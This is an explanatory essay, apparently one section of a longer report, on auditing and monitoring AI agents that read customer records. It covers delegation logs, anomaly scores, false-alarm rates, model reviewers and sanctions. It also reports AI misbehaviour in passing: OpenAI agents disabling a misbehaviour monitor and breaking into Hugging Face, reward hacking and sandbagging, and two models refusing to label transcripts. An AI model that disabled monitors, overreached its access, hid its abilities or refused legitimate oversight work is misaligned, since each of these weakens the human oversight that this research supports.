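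*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that ordinary audit logs, even combined with records of which step triggered which, cannot in general show everything an agent did under a particular permission. A permission can last through many runs, and those runs can overlap. Suppose two workers each let an agent handle refunds all afternoon through the same sub-agent. Once queries overlap and some fail and run again, an auditor who matches entries by time can only guess whose permission a given entry falls under. The paper proposes recording which permission each action belongs to, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened without reading the prompts or the customers' data.

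The database should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it, delete it or switch it off. Rao (2026) reports a real case at OpenAI in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*.

In their draft for NIST, Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof but do not yet answer the question. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) proposes a method. The user signs the original request with a digital signature, a code that shows who produced a message and whether anyone has changed it. Each agent then signs what it passes on and links it cryptographically to the previous step. An outside auditor can check the whole chain and see which agent was responsible for each decision to delegate.

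An auditor could use the signatures to tell who ordered a look-up, but not whether it was necessary. The signatures also cover only the steps that agents take through the protocol. An unrecorded route into the data, like the FBI's advanced filter, would leave auditors with nothing to check.

Most companies seem far from keeping such records. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68% said their organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under a human's identity, and only 36% gave agents their own identities. The figures overlap because many organisations did more than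 one of these.

Aembit, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, sells identity software for agents, so it had an interest in finding a problem. The answers are also almost a year old. But even if the true share were half the reported 68%, about a third of organisations would struggle to tell whether an employee or an agent had opened a record.

### Which patterns still look suspicious

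Many alerts about employees depend on human limits. Police chief Michael Steffman's searches between midnight and 4 a.m. stood out because few people work at those hours, but an agent may run all night. Opening 5,500 accounts in a day was extraordinary for a Twitter engineer, but an agent might need to read that many for a routine report. An agent also has no surname, neighbours or former partners, so software can check for personal connections to the people whose records are opened only if the log names the worker who gave the agent its task.

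Comparing agents with their peers can miss a fault they all share. A shop's refund agents, for example, may all be copies of one model with the same instructions. If every copy reads the customer's full purchase history before each refund, none of them will look unusual.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a monitoring method that compares each run with other runs across the fleet. It uses a *z*-score:

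*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *d*

Here *x* is the value for the run under test, *m* is the average for the other runs and *d* is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. If other refunds take four reads on average, with a standard deviation of one, a refund that takes 20 reads has a *z*-score of 16. The method leaves the run under test out of the average because an extreme value would raise the average and so look less extreme. The method would miss a fault that affected the whole fleet.

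The agent's task is a better baseline. A refund agent starts with an order number, so software can check every record the agent reads against that order and flag the first one that concerns another customer. A limit on volume would miss a single improper read. Comparing reads with the task works much less well for open-ended work such as a fraud investigation.

Agents may also do routine tasks more regularly than employees do. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns stable patterns from an agent's past runs and checks whether new runs fit them. On its own benchmark, it detected anomalies better than several general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. But *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) stresses that agents do not always take the same steps, even on the same task. A new version of the underlying model could also change every agent's behavior at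 once and set off thousands of alerts.

Investigators can rerun an agent's suspicious task with altered evidence, as Anthropic did after its break-ins, which is impossible with an employee.

### False alarms in ten million reads

In the hospital example, 100 out of a million accesses were improper, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produced about 10,000 false alerts. A large company's agents could easily read ten million records in the time it takes employees to read one million. If the same share of reads is improper, there will be 1,000 improper ones to find. At five minutes per alert, the workload would be:

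| Proper reads wrongly flagged | Improper reads caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99,990 | 0.9% | About 8,400 hours |
| 0.4% | 83% | 39,996 | 2% | About 3,400 hours |
| 0.01% | 95% | About 1,000 | 49% | About 160 hours |

The middle row uses the error rates that Anthropic measured for its auto mode classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by its staff's agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. The agents' actions were mostly coding, so the rates for customer records could be quite different, and 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

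Anthropic reached the 0.4% rate by checking actions in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower check of the flagged actions then removed most of the false alarms, but it also cleared some overreaching actions, raising the miss rate to 17%. Organisations that send alerts to people will often face the same choice between overwhelming reviewers and missing more misuse.

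Grouping reads by task reduces the number of false alerts. If each task takes ten reads, ten million reads come from a million tasks. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of tasks would then produce about 10,000 false alerts, the same number as in the hospital example. Exact checks help even more. If refund agents may read only the order in the complaint, the database can refuse all other reads, and reviewers need to look only at the refusals.

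### Using one model to review another

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates detectors that use explicit signals from those in which a model reads the log in context. A model can consider circumstances that a simple count would miss, but what it reads can also mislead it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared the two approaches on a narrower problem, agents that report success when they have failed. On simulated customer-service tasks, with the same amount of human review, a simple statistical detector found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran more than 3,000 times faster. But when the detector flagged 10% of runs, half of the flags were wrong.

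If 10% of runs were flagged and half of those flags were right, at least 5% of all runs were false successes. Improper reads may be hundreds of times rarer, so a company looking for them would find that a much smaller share of its flags were correct.

*TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to tell faulty agent runs from normal ones, while its own specially trained detector did better and could also locate the faulty step. An organisation could then stop the agent before its next action. However, the faulty runs were altered versions of correct ones, and real misuse may be less obvious.

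Newer models are better reviewers. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several on transcripts that people had labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best model caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). On a million refund tasks, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alerts. Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

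METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had to rely on AI reviewers when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that its reviewing agents might have made undetected errors. When reading a transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the agent's viewpoint. This is a good reason to test a reviewing model without the agent's explanations, as Anthropic does, even though an investigator may need them later.

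OpenAI also uses a model to review its internal coding agents after each session (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The model examines the agents' actions and reasoning, then passes suspicious cases to people. In five months, it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests. People can easily handle that many alerts, but as with the NSA's list of 12 cases, a low total does not show how much the model missed.

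### Substitutes for the fear of punishment

Dismissal and prosecution deter employees who expect to be caught. In the hospital trial, a single warning email stopped nearly all repeat snooping. But a refund agent may finish its work and shut down before anyone reads an alert. The next agent starts with no memory of the warning unless someone adds it to its instructions.

An immediate refusal can still change what an agent does in the same run. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, and if the agent is blocked repeatedly with no user present, the software ends the run. Both measures act only on the blocked agent, so they don't deter other agents.

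Revoking an agent's access is the closest equivalent to suspending an employee. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 49% of respondents said their organisations would disable an agent's identity or cancel its tokens, and 42% would shut down the computing environment it runs in. Only 33% could change its access rules in real time. Revocation stops the misuse quickly, but a replacement with the same model, instructions and permissions may repeat it. If many agents share an account, disabling it also stops all their legitimate work, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

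Retraining can have a wider effect than punishing an employee, because a change to a model affects every copy of it. The shop usually can't retrain the model itself, since another company developed it, but it can report the problem, switch models, or change the agent's instructions and tools. Retraining also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations, as the new failures in Lynch and colleagues' tests showed.

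Legal liability could give the deploying organisation a reason to act before anything goes wrong. A company can lose money and customers, and its managers decide how much access agents get and how many people review alerts. Responsibility inside companies is currently often unclear, and staff have little reason to narrow an agent's access if none of them is responsible for it. Help Net Security reports that when an agent does something unwanted, 28% of organisations hold security or IT staff responsible, 25% developers or engineers, and 18% business or product owners. Another 15% of respondents did not know who was responsible.

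The FTC could act on Uber's poor monitoring of staff only because the company had promised to do better. If companies were liable only for misuse that was discovered, those with the worst logs might pay the least. Regulators could avoid this by penalising excessive access, ignored alerts and missing logs without waiting for proof that an agent had harmed a particular customer.

Ordinary sanctions still work on the people who use agents. A support worker who tells an agent to find an ex-partner's address has misused the data just as much as one who types the search, and the employer can dismiss them for it. The worker may claim that the agent misunderstood the request or made the search by itself, and sometimes that will be true. Workers should not lose their jobs over searches they never requested, so the employer needs to check such claims against a log that keeps the worker's original request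 alongside the agent's queries.
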